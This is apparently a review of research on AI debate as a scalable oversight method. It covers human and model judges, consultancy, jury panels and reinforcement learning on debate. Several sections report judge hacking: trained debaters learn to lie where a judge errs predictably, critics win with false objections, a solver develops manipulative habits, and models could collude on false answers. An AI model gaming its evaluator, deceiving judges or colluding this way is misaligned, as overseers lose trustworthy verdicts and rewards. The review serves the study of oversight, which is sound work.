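About half the participants in each condition began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main debate condition, these participants' accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, while the accuracy of those with a true general belief rose from 62 to 70 per cent. Neither change was significant on its own. The group with false beliefs had more mistakes to correct, and its accuracy after the debate was still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

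In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of those views, to judge 121 factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o and could cite reference sources. Each session lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions in both conditions. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

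Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy. Before the debates, judges with a mainstream outlook were right 64 per cent of the time and sceptical judges 62 per cent, and both groups gained about seven points. The initial gap may have been small because many of the claims did not follow from a mainstream outlook. For example, a firm supporter of masks might reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

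After hearing a single consultant, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63 to 56 per cent, while sceptical judges' accuracy rose from 59 to 64 per cent. Final accuracy was 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy among mainstream judges and 5 points higher among sceptical judges, but the 5-point difference was not significant (p = 0.2). The gap between the two groups' results could also be due to chance (p = 0.13), so the study does not establish that debate helps one group more than the other.

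Rahman and colleagues also counted changes of mind separately for judges who were unsure at the start and judges who were confident.

| Confidence at the start | Wrong judges who became right: debate | Wrong judges who became right: consultancy | Right judges who became wrong: debate | Right judges who became wrong: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | 61.5 per cent | 53.6 per cent | 11.8 per cent | 40.7 per cent |
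| 40 to 70 | 50.0 per cent | 46.5 per cent | 20.2 per cent | 35.6 per cent |
| Above 70 | 33.3 per cent | 41.9 per cent | 13.1 per cent | 26.7 per cent |

The pattern is the same as in the experiment on science and technology. Debate and consultancy corrected similar shares of mistakes, with no significant differences between them. But at every level of confidence, debate led significantly fewer judges than consultancy to abandon a correct answer. After a debate, judges who were wrong and confident changed their minds about half as often as those who were wrong and unsure.

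Consultants persuaded 75 per cent of the judges who disagreed with them when the consultant was right, and 51 per cent when it was wrong. This difference does little to help a judge who doesn't know whether the consultant is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that true and false arguments from a single model were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their answer. False arguments were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth.

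If confident verdicts are more often right, developers could use those and discard the rest. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. Among people who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, 61 per cent of all verdicts were right, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 85. But only 28 per cent of verdicts were given with that much confidence. People with low confidence before the debate gained about four points more than the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

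The COVID-19 judges were overconfident in both conditions. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). A lower score is better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

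### When the judge cannot read the text

Earlier studies used reading comprehension, because researchers can give the debaters a long text and let the judge see little or none of it. In one of the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write a convincing argument for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text then saw both arguments, but this did not help them choose the right answer.

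In a second experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments so that each side could answer the other (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*). Judges did about as well with the arguments as without them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reports the first clear success in this line of work. The debaters could read a text that the judges could not see. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and they reached their verdicts with less information. Most of the debaters behind this result were people, many from a university debating team. Debates between AI models showed no benefit.

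A few months later, models also did well as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Copies of GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, argued for three rounds over questions about science-fiction stories of several thousand words. The researchers trained 30 human judges, kept the 21 who passed a selection phase, and collected 953 verdicts in the final test.

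| What the judge had to go on | People | Best model judge |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60 per cent | 48 per cent |
| A consultant, who was right half the time | 78 per cent | 54 per cent |
| A debate | 88 per cent | 76 per cent |

The judges' stated confidence was also a good guide to which verdicts were right. When the researchers kept only verdicts on finished debates with a stated confidence of at least 75 per cent, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and judges answered 94 per cent of those correctly. These judges tended to be underconfident, unlike the COVID-19 judges. The two studies differ in subject, training and selection of judges, so they don't show which of these caused the difference.

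The reading studies suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they would otherwise lack, an explanation that Carro and colleagues favour. But hiding the text was only one of several changes between 2022 and 2024. The debates also became longer, and researchers compared debate with a consultant, who misleads people half the time, instead of with no arguments. Debate can be better than consultancy without being better than no help at all. Khan and colleagues made both comparisons, and judges did better with debate in both.

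It is also the study in which judges came closest to hearing conclusive refutations. A program marked every quotation that matched the story's text, so judges could be certain that the story contained those words. But they still had to decide what the quotation implied about a story they had not read.

Khan and colleagues examined every wrong verdict and found that in 67 per cent of those that followed debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly. Often the debater never used a passage in the story that clearly proved the answer or disproved an opponent's claim. In 26 per cent of the wrong verdicts, quotations could not easily show the right answer, and in 14 per cent the answer required a large inference from the text. Judges' inattention contributed to a quarter of the errors, and an error could have more than one cause.

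After consultancies, by contrast, judges most often erred because they had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. This happened in 74 per cent of the wrong verdicts. An opponent with access to the text could have quoted that evidence without waiting for a question.

### What researchers varied within a study

Researchers never tested most of the differences between these experiments. The rows below cover features that they changed while keeping the rest of the set-up much the same.

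| Feature | Comparison | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the judge (Khan and colleagues) | Reading a finished debate or commenting after each round | People | No difference in accuracy |
| Number of rounds (Khan and colleagues) | One to six | Models | No gain from more rounds, and weaker judges became less accurate |
| Verified quotations (Khan and colleagues) | Arguments alone, both together, or quotations alone | One model | Accuracy rose in that order |
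| Order of the two arguments (Carro and colleagues) | True side first or second | Models | Large effect on three small models, none on Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Number of judges (Carro and colleagues) | Three or seven | Models | No significant difference in final accuracy |

Only the first row comes from human judges, and its result surprised Khan and colleagues. Questions seem useful because they let a judge direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about, but the debaters may already have been addressing the main points. Questions might still help in a longer exchange, or when a debater evades an objection, as debaters did in OpenAI's 2019 physics debates.

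GPT-4-Turbo judged about as accurately after six rounds of debate as after one or two, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, got worse after the second round. Extra rounds should help if they give the honest side time to expose lies, but Khan and colleagues suggest that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on, and that the honest one was too poor at finding new quotations to use the time. Accuracy in consultancy improved with more rounds, possibly because further questions made the judge less deferential. None of these studies compared three rounds with six for human judges.

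Without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not check it. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations, with no arguments. The debaters' explanations therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, at least with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Khan and colleagues kept the explanations in their main experiment because people would find bare quotations hard to follow.

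The order of the arguments could change a model's verdict even though the debaters had written at the same time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, chose the true statement 83 per cent of the time when the argument for it came first and 42 per cent when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, another small model, the figures were 68 and 27 per cent. Earlier experiments in which the debaters took turns had found a bias towards the second speaker, but they also used different judges, so the change in format may not be the reason. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues showed very little bias of this kind after debates.

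Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and another model select the most persuasive. As debaters became better at winning, the model judge became more accurate, because the selection improved true arguments more than false ones. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found the same contrast between debate and consultancy when it compared human debaters with less skilled AI debaters. However, selecting the best of 16 arguments optimises for winning much less strongly than training does.

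### Three judges instead of one

Juries might do better than single judges if their members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this on people by sorting the existing verdicts of 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority answer was correct in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after. When they weighted each vote by the judge's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028).

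Some of the improvement is a matter of arithmetic. If each judge is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

When *p* is 0.45, the majority's chance of being right is about 0.43, and when *p* is 0.60, it is about 0.65. If debate moves individuals from 45 to 60 per cent, the majority therefore gains 22 points, compared with 15 for each person. Voting magnifies any advantage the judges have, and it would also magnify errors they share. It improves accuracy after the debate because most judges are then right.

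Weighting by confidence added two more correct groups before the debate and two more after it, so it did not increase the gain. The groups came from a pool that included the 92 judges in the main debate condition, so their success is not separate evidence that debate works. Nobody has yet recruited a jury and tested it under these rules.

Letting judges talk to one another did not make them more accurate. In a separate condition, small groups discussed the debate for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 52 per cent before the debate, 63 per cent after it and 62 per cent after the discussion, but confidence rose by another five points, much as it did after consultancy. When one person discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, accuracy went from 54 to 57 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

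### When the judges are models

Developers who train models through debate will usually need models as judges, because training requires far more verdicts than people can supply. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates, all of which scored lower than the debaters on standard tests. They tested each judge both without instructions about what to believe and with a prompt that assigned it a true or false general belief.

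| Judge | Correct with no assigned belief, before and after | Correct with a false assigned belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 and 78.9 per cent | 13.1 and 8.1 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 and 90.4 per cent | 16.7 and 5.6 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 and 84.8 per cent | 17.7 and 26.8 per cent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 and 96.0 per cent | 6.1 and 7.6 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 and 91.3 per cent | 3.5 and 20.2 per cent |

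When the models were assigned no belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The models probably knew most of the facts already, so there was little for the debate to add and the dishonest side had many correct answers to attack. Three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. The human judges gained more, but they started at 41 per cent, so their larger gain does not show that people are better judges of arguments. Most of these models were still right more often than people after the debate.

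The results for judges assigned false beliefs are hard to interpret. Debate corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o to some extent but pushed GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the falsehood. The prompt told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective, to ignore its general knowledge and to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may be failing to follow the argument, or it may be following the instruction to answer from its assigned perspective. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

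Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and shared this information with the debaters. After debate, GPT-4o judged 78.5 per cent of claims correctly with this information and 69.8 per cent without it, while people judged 70.1 per cent correctly. The two studies used different claims, debaters and prompts, so we cannot tell why assigned beliefs did less harm here.

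Increasing the panel from three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to seven made no significant difference, as one would expect if copies of a model make the same mistakes. When three copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Judges in the minority gave up their answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for judges in the majority. Minority judges appeared to give up correct answers more often than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant.

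Discussion did help panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. The researchers also gave these judges different demographic backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of backgrounds was responsible.

Keeping only the most confident verdicts worked fairly well for people but can fail badly with models. In the panels, judges assigned a false belief in the prompt were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. A developer who filtered this way would mostly keep verdicts that agreed with the assigned belief.

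## Predictable errors by judges and verdicts used as training rewards

A judge with a false belief will tend to make the same mistake whenever the subject comes up, so a debater can learn to exploit it.

Suppose two judges each judge 90 per cent of questions correctly. The first makes mistakes at random. The second gets every question of one recognisable kind wrong, which makes up a tenth of the total, and no others. Alice knows the truth and chooses which answer to defend, and Bob defends the other. The table shows how often Alice wins.

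| Alice's strategy | Judge with random errors | Judge with predictable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Always dishonest | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Dishonest only about the second judge's weak subject | 82 per cent | 100 per cent |

Both judges would get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test. Honesty is Alice's best strategy with the first judge, but training with the second would teach her to lie on a tenth of the questions and win every debate. Winning by exploiting a judge's predictable error, rather than by being right, is called judge hacking.

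Asking the judge again helps only if the errors are random. Kenton and colleagues average eight votes from their judge, but this removes little error if the votes tend to be wrong together. When any two votes have errors with a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* votes is only as steady as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for panels of Qwen3 models on one test. At 0.95, eight votes are worth about 1.05 independent ones, and so are a million.

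Different models can also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 83 cases in which a judging system called Jev was confidently wrong. The median verdict of three language models repeated its error in 82 of them. People share weaknesses too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in oversight.

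### Errors that a debater can reach

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving considers what a protocol could do if people are wrong about some questions and nobody knows which. He assumes only that they are wrong about at most a small share, ε, of questions. Asking the same question several times can overcome random errors but not systematic ones, so the protocol has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

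Irving proposes letting Bob replace the human answers to up to a share ε of the questions with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins at equilibrium exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on that scale. Suppose her argument rests on 200 human answers, all equally likely to come up, and ε is 1 per cent. Bob can then reverse two of them. Alice still wins if 150 answers support her and she needs only 101, but she loses if her argument needs all 200 to support her. Some true claims will therefore lose, as they do in the protocols for stable arguments.

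It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people judge wrongly. People may be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer half of their debates to that 1 per cent. Developers can see which questions the debaters bring to the judge, but may still not know how often people answer them wrongly.

Bob also can't write down in advance every question whose answer he would reject. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question separately, as in cross-examination. Developers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. However, Bob would have to work out a great deal before the debate, and Irving isn't sure how to avoid this.

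One reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers, and that developers could otherwise raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. The second method bases the safety margin on how large ε can get before useful progress stops, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

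Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) also call for solutions in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, so a judge has to be reliable about the worst claims debaters can bring up, not just on average. Suppose Alice supports a true claim with 100 true subclaims, and the judge would wrongly reject one of them. If Bob knows which one, he can dispute it and win, even though the judge is right about the other 99.

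Voudouris and colleagues argue that varied juries could reduce this risk, though a vote cannot remove a bias that all the jurors share. Carro and colleagues' results with panels of judges are consistent with this, but the debaters in those tests had to defend assigned statements and could not search for the judges' weakest points.

Changing the protocol may not be enough. Irving has described debate as a way to speed up a much larger evaluation, in which people would examine every branch of an argument. If human biases make the full evaluation unsafe, a debate that reproduces its result perfectly is unsafe too. His example is AI systems that do safety research, which many organisations plan to supervise with methods like debate. The relevant bias is that people tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

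### Persuasive systems on both sides

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results are a reason for caution about relying on a single AI adviser. They also suggest that experiments with human debaters may underestimate how much AI debaters can sway a judge.

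The finding's implications for a debate between two such systems are less clear. If both become more persuasive by the same amount, neither gains an advantage from that alone. The effect on the verdict depends on whether the added skill helps more with exposing a lie or hiding one. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, but a different judge or stronger training could produce the opposite result. Success at raising donations can't show which would happen, because a decision to donate has no correct answer to check it against.

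Participants in the study by Carro and colleagues became more accurate after debates between two copies of a strong model, but neither copy had trained on thousands of verdicts from the people it was trying to convince.

### When the verdict changes the model

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, stress that the original debate proposal uses debate to train models, which they think many people in technical AI safety have overlooked. When verdicts are used as training rewards, a wrong verdict leaves the judge with a false belief and also rewards the debater who won.

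In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model gives several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above their average. If four answers score 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, the average is 0.50, and training reinforces whatever produced the first.

Suppose the judge realises the next day that the first answer was wrong. The score has already changed the model's weights, and the altered model has since written more answers and received more scores. Giving the old answer a lower score would push the model away from it but would not restore the earlier model. Developers could retrain from a saved copy with corrected scores, but they would first have to discover the error and find out when it began to matter. For training, a judge's willingness to reconsider is therefore most useful before the reward is fixed.

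Stopping early is difficult for a similar reason. Developers can see that accuracy is falling while rewards rise only if they have correct answers to compare with. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually have no such answers in the fields where they most need a model judge.

### How many wrong verdicts training can tolerate

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system will not cause serious harm in a particular setting. The one that Buhl and colleagues sketch for a research agent that might sabotage its work makes four main claims:

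1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. Doing well in debate implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become significantly less honest while in use.
4. The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

The second and fourth claims leave room for wrong verdicts, but how much room depends on the kind of error. Honesty still pays if the judge errs at random less than half the time, but learning is slower. If the judge is wrong with probability *e*, an honest debater's share of wins exceeds a liar's by 1 − 2*e*, and the number of debates needed to detect this advantage equally clearly is proportional to

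*e*(1 − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)²

A judge who is wrong 40 per cent of the time needs about 43 times as many debates as one who is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

More debates do not help with predictable errors. In the earlier example, the judge is predictably wrong about a tenth of the questions, and the best-trained debater lies about that tenth. Developers who want an agent that lies in at most one task in 1,000 may need a judge whose exploitable errors affect at most one task in 1,000.

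Whether even that rate is acceptable depends on the agent's work. Two false results in 2,000 tasks may only waste time if other results would expose them, but one could be disastrous if it persuades the company to release a dangerous system. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also predicts that AI systems' outputs will be more correlated than people's, so a company that combines many results may become too confident that its system is safe. The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* adds that debate has no good solution yet for combining correlated evidence.

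For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the agent while it is in use. This could correct an agent that is becoming dishonest, but only if the judge notices. If the agent can exploit a weakness in the judge, continued training will keep rewarding the agent for doing so.

### Whether a critic makes the reward more accurate

A safety case of this kind needs verdicts that developers can trust as rewards. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a small part of this requirement. They asked whether a critic helps a weaker judge mark answers correctly before any training.

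One model writes a solution and argues for it over two rounds. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution, decides whether it agrees and argues for that view. The judge can see the problem and the solution throughout. The consultancy condition has no critic, but the first model still defends its own solution, so it never has to argue for something it considers false. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check.

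The researchers measured success by macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. They did not use accuracy because a judge can score well on it by accepting everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts all 100 is right 70 per cent of the time but never catches a mistake. This judge's macro-F1 would be 0.41, the average of 0.82 for the correct solutions and zero for the incorrect ones.

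| Task | Debaters (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74 per cent) | Qwen3.5-35B (65 per cent) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68 per cent) | gpt-oss-20B (59 per cent) | +1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65 per cent) | Qwen3-4B (52 per cent) | −0.2 points, not significant |
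| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63 per cent) | Gemini 3 Flash (13 per cent) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61 per cent) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29 per cent) | +15.7 points |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what it says. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge at this. The judge also checked solutions much less often once there was a critic, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

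Even a conclusive refutation carries no more weight than an opinion if the judge does not check it. But this explanation rests on five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it is unclear from the experiment which condition matters more. The debaters and judges also came from the same model families. In the discussion of the researchers' forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, one participant noted that a critic from the judge's model family might miss the same errors as the judge.

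Where debate helped, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider this the more useful improvement for training. Accepting an incorrect solution reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward from the model. Rejecting a correct solution is more serious if the critic is also being trained, because the critic may be rewarded for a false objection.

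Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so one critique provided almost all of the benefit. However, the experiment kept the models' behaviour fixed, and a critic trained on the verdicts may learn to make objections that the judge can't assess without a reply.

### What happens under training

Even selecting among finished answers can produce some judge hacking. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) increased the number of attempts from one to 20 on ten programming questions and selected the answer that did best with the judge. Without a critic, the selected answers won more often but were correct less often as the number of attempts rose. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Selecting better critiques as well produced only small gains, which were not statistically significant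 with ten questions.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a training run in which, between steps 101 and 150, the judge accepted 99.97 per cent of the model's wrong answers that were complete and 97 per cent of those cut off by a length limit. The answers contained ordinary mistakes, such as slips in arithmetic, and the researchers saw no strange strings of symbols designed to confuse the judge.

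*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) had already reported some benefit from training debaters, the first such result after earlier work found no significant gain. The models debated questions about written passages and had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

Wells and colleagues moved to mathematics, training a solver and a critic with a weaker model as judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections. Both can happen at once because training depends on differences between scores. Suppose false objections lower a correct solution's score from 0.75 to 0.50 and a wrong one's from 0.40 to 0.15. The correct solution still scores 0.35 higher, but the critic gains 0.25 each time and learns to make more false objections.

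The model in this experiment could already solve most of the problems, which came from a fairly easy collection. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues chose harder problems, similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could on its own solve 66.7 per cent of the test problems. The model they trained, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it. They used the correct answers for training only in a separate run, which showed what training with perfect verdicts could achieve.

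| Training method | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 per cent |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 per cent |
| Correct answers in place of a judge | 77.3 per cent |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the first and last rows. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened later in training. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When training was 30 per cent complete, one manipulative habit with no mathematical content appeared in about 90 per cent of the solver's answers. With a critic, the solver did not develop the same habits, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

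To measure judge hacking directly, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. Some of this difference may be due to slower learning, because the researchers reduced the learning rate to a quarter in debates to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning would delay hacking as well as progress, but it does not obviously explain the higher peak.

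The judge rules only on the final answer in the solver's original solution, so a critic can prove that a step is wrong and still lose, because the solver may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning. This could not happen under the 2018 rules. Once a step has been refuted, the judge may then have to work out the answer alone, which is much harder than checking one step. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

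Rewards also affected the models' behaviour more than instructions did. One version of the critic's prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, which it did often early in training but rarely later, since doing so brought little reward. When other prompts told the solver to give wrong answers, training led it back to solving problems correctly, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

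In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the experiment. The limit kept the game balanced, but it also leaves an honest critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without restrictions like these.

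They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now won by swaying the judge with confident false accusations. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable, and final accuracy almost matched that of the normal judge without a reply. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge. The value of another turn therefore seems to depend on whether the judge can already recognise a bad objection.

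In a further test, the researchers trained the critic using correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. The judge's votes may have been too noisy or too hard to change. A critic that can locate a mistake may therefore still fail to get a correct verdict.

Showing the judge a pair of solutions to choose between led to faster hacking, and making the solver write numbered steps lowered its accuracy. Versions of debate that allowed draws, or that used a critic that did not train with the solver, did no better than the judge alone.

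### Letting the debaters agree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the judge's task easier by removing the competition between the models. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, looks for the point on which the disagreement depends and decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They continue until they agree or reach five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and gives an answer.

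A model may adopt its opponent's answer without penalty, since the aim is to find the truth together, whereas Alice lost by giving up Alaska for Hawaii. The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, each answered correctly by only one of the two models. The judges were two much weaker models, which averaged 19.6 per cent accuracy without help. The table shows the judges' average accuracy under each method, and how often the better of the two models was right by itself.

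| Pair of models | Better model alone | Judge reads two independent arguments | Judge reads a debate | Judge reads an attempt to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4 per cent | 59.3 per cent | 52.2 per cent | 56.5 per cent |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9 per cent | 54.6 per cent | 46.3 per cent | 67.6 per cent |
| Both pairs | 64.6 per cent | 57.0 per cent | 49.2 per cent | 62.1 per cent |

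Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. But debate is a weak baseline here, because choosing between the two models' answers at random would be right half the time. A developer who knew which model was usually stronger would have done slightly better overall by always using that model's answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the judges also did better when they read two independent arguments than when the models tried to agree.

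The judges did very little checking. When the models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The models agreed on almost every question, but more than a third of the final answers were wrong, so most of these errors must have been false agreements that the judge approved. In each of these false agreements, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, a model gave up the right answer it had started with.

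They attribute successful agreements to well-calibrated models, meaning models whose confidence matches how often they are right, but their evidence is weak. They counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75 and measured the squared error separately for moves that ended in right and wrong answers. A model that always reported high confidence, regardless of whether it was right, would score 0.06 on the right answers and 0.56 on the wrong ones. The models tested scored 0.07 to 0.14 on right answers and 0.41 to 0.55 on wrong ones, so they may have been confident most of the time.

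Disagreement resolution helped weak judges most. In a further comparison with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with it than with debate, while two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Stronger judges may learn something from a dispute, which they miss when the models settle it themselves.

The researchers assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They warn that models could also collude on a false answer, and they did not use the method for training. If developers rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, and the judge nearly always did, the models could earn the reward by agreeing on almost any answer.
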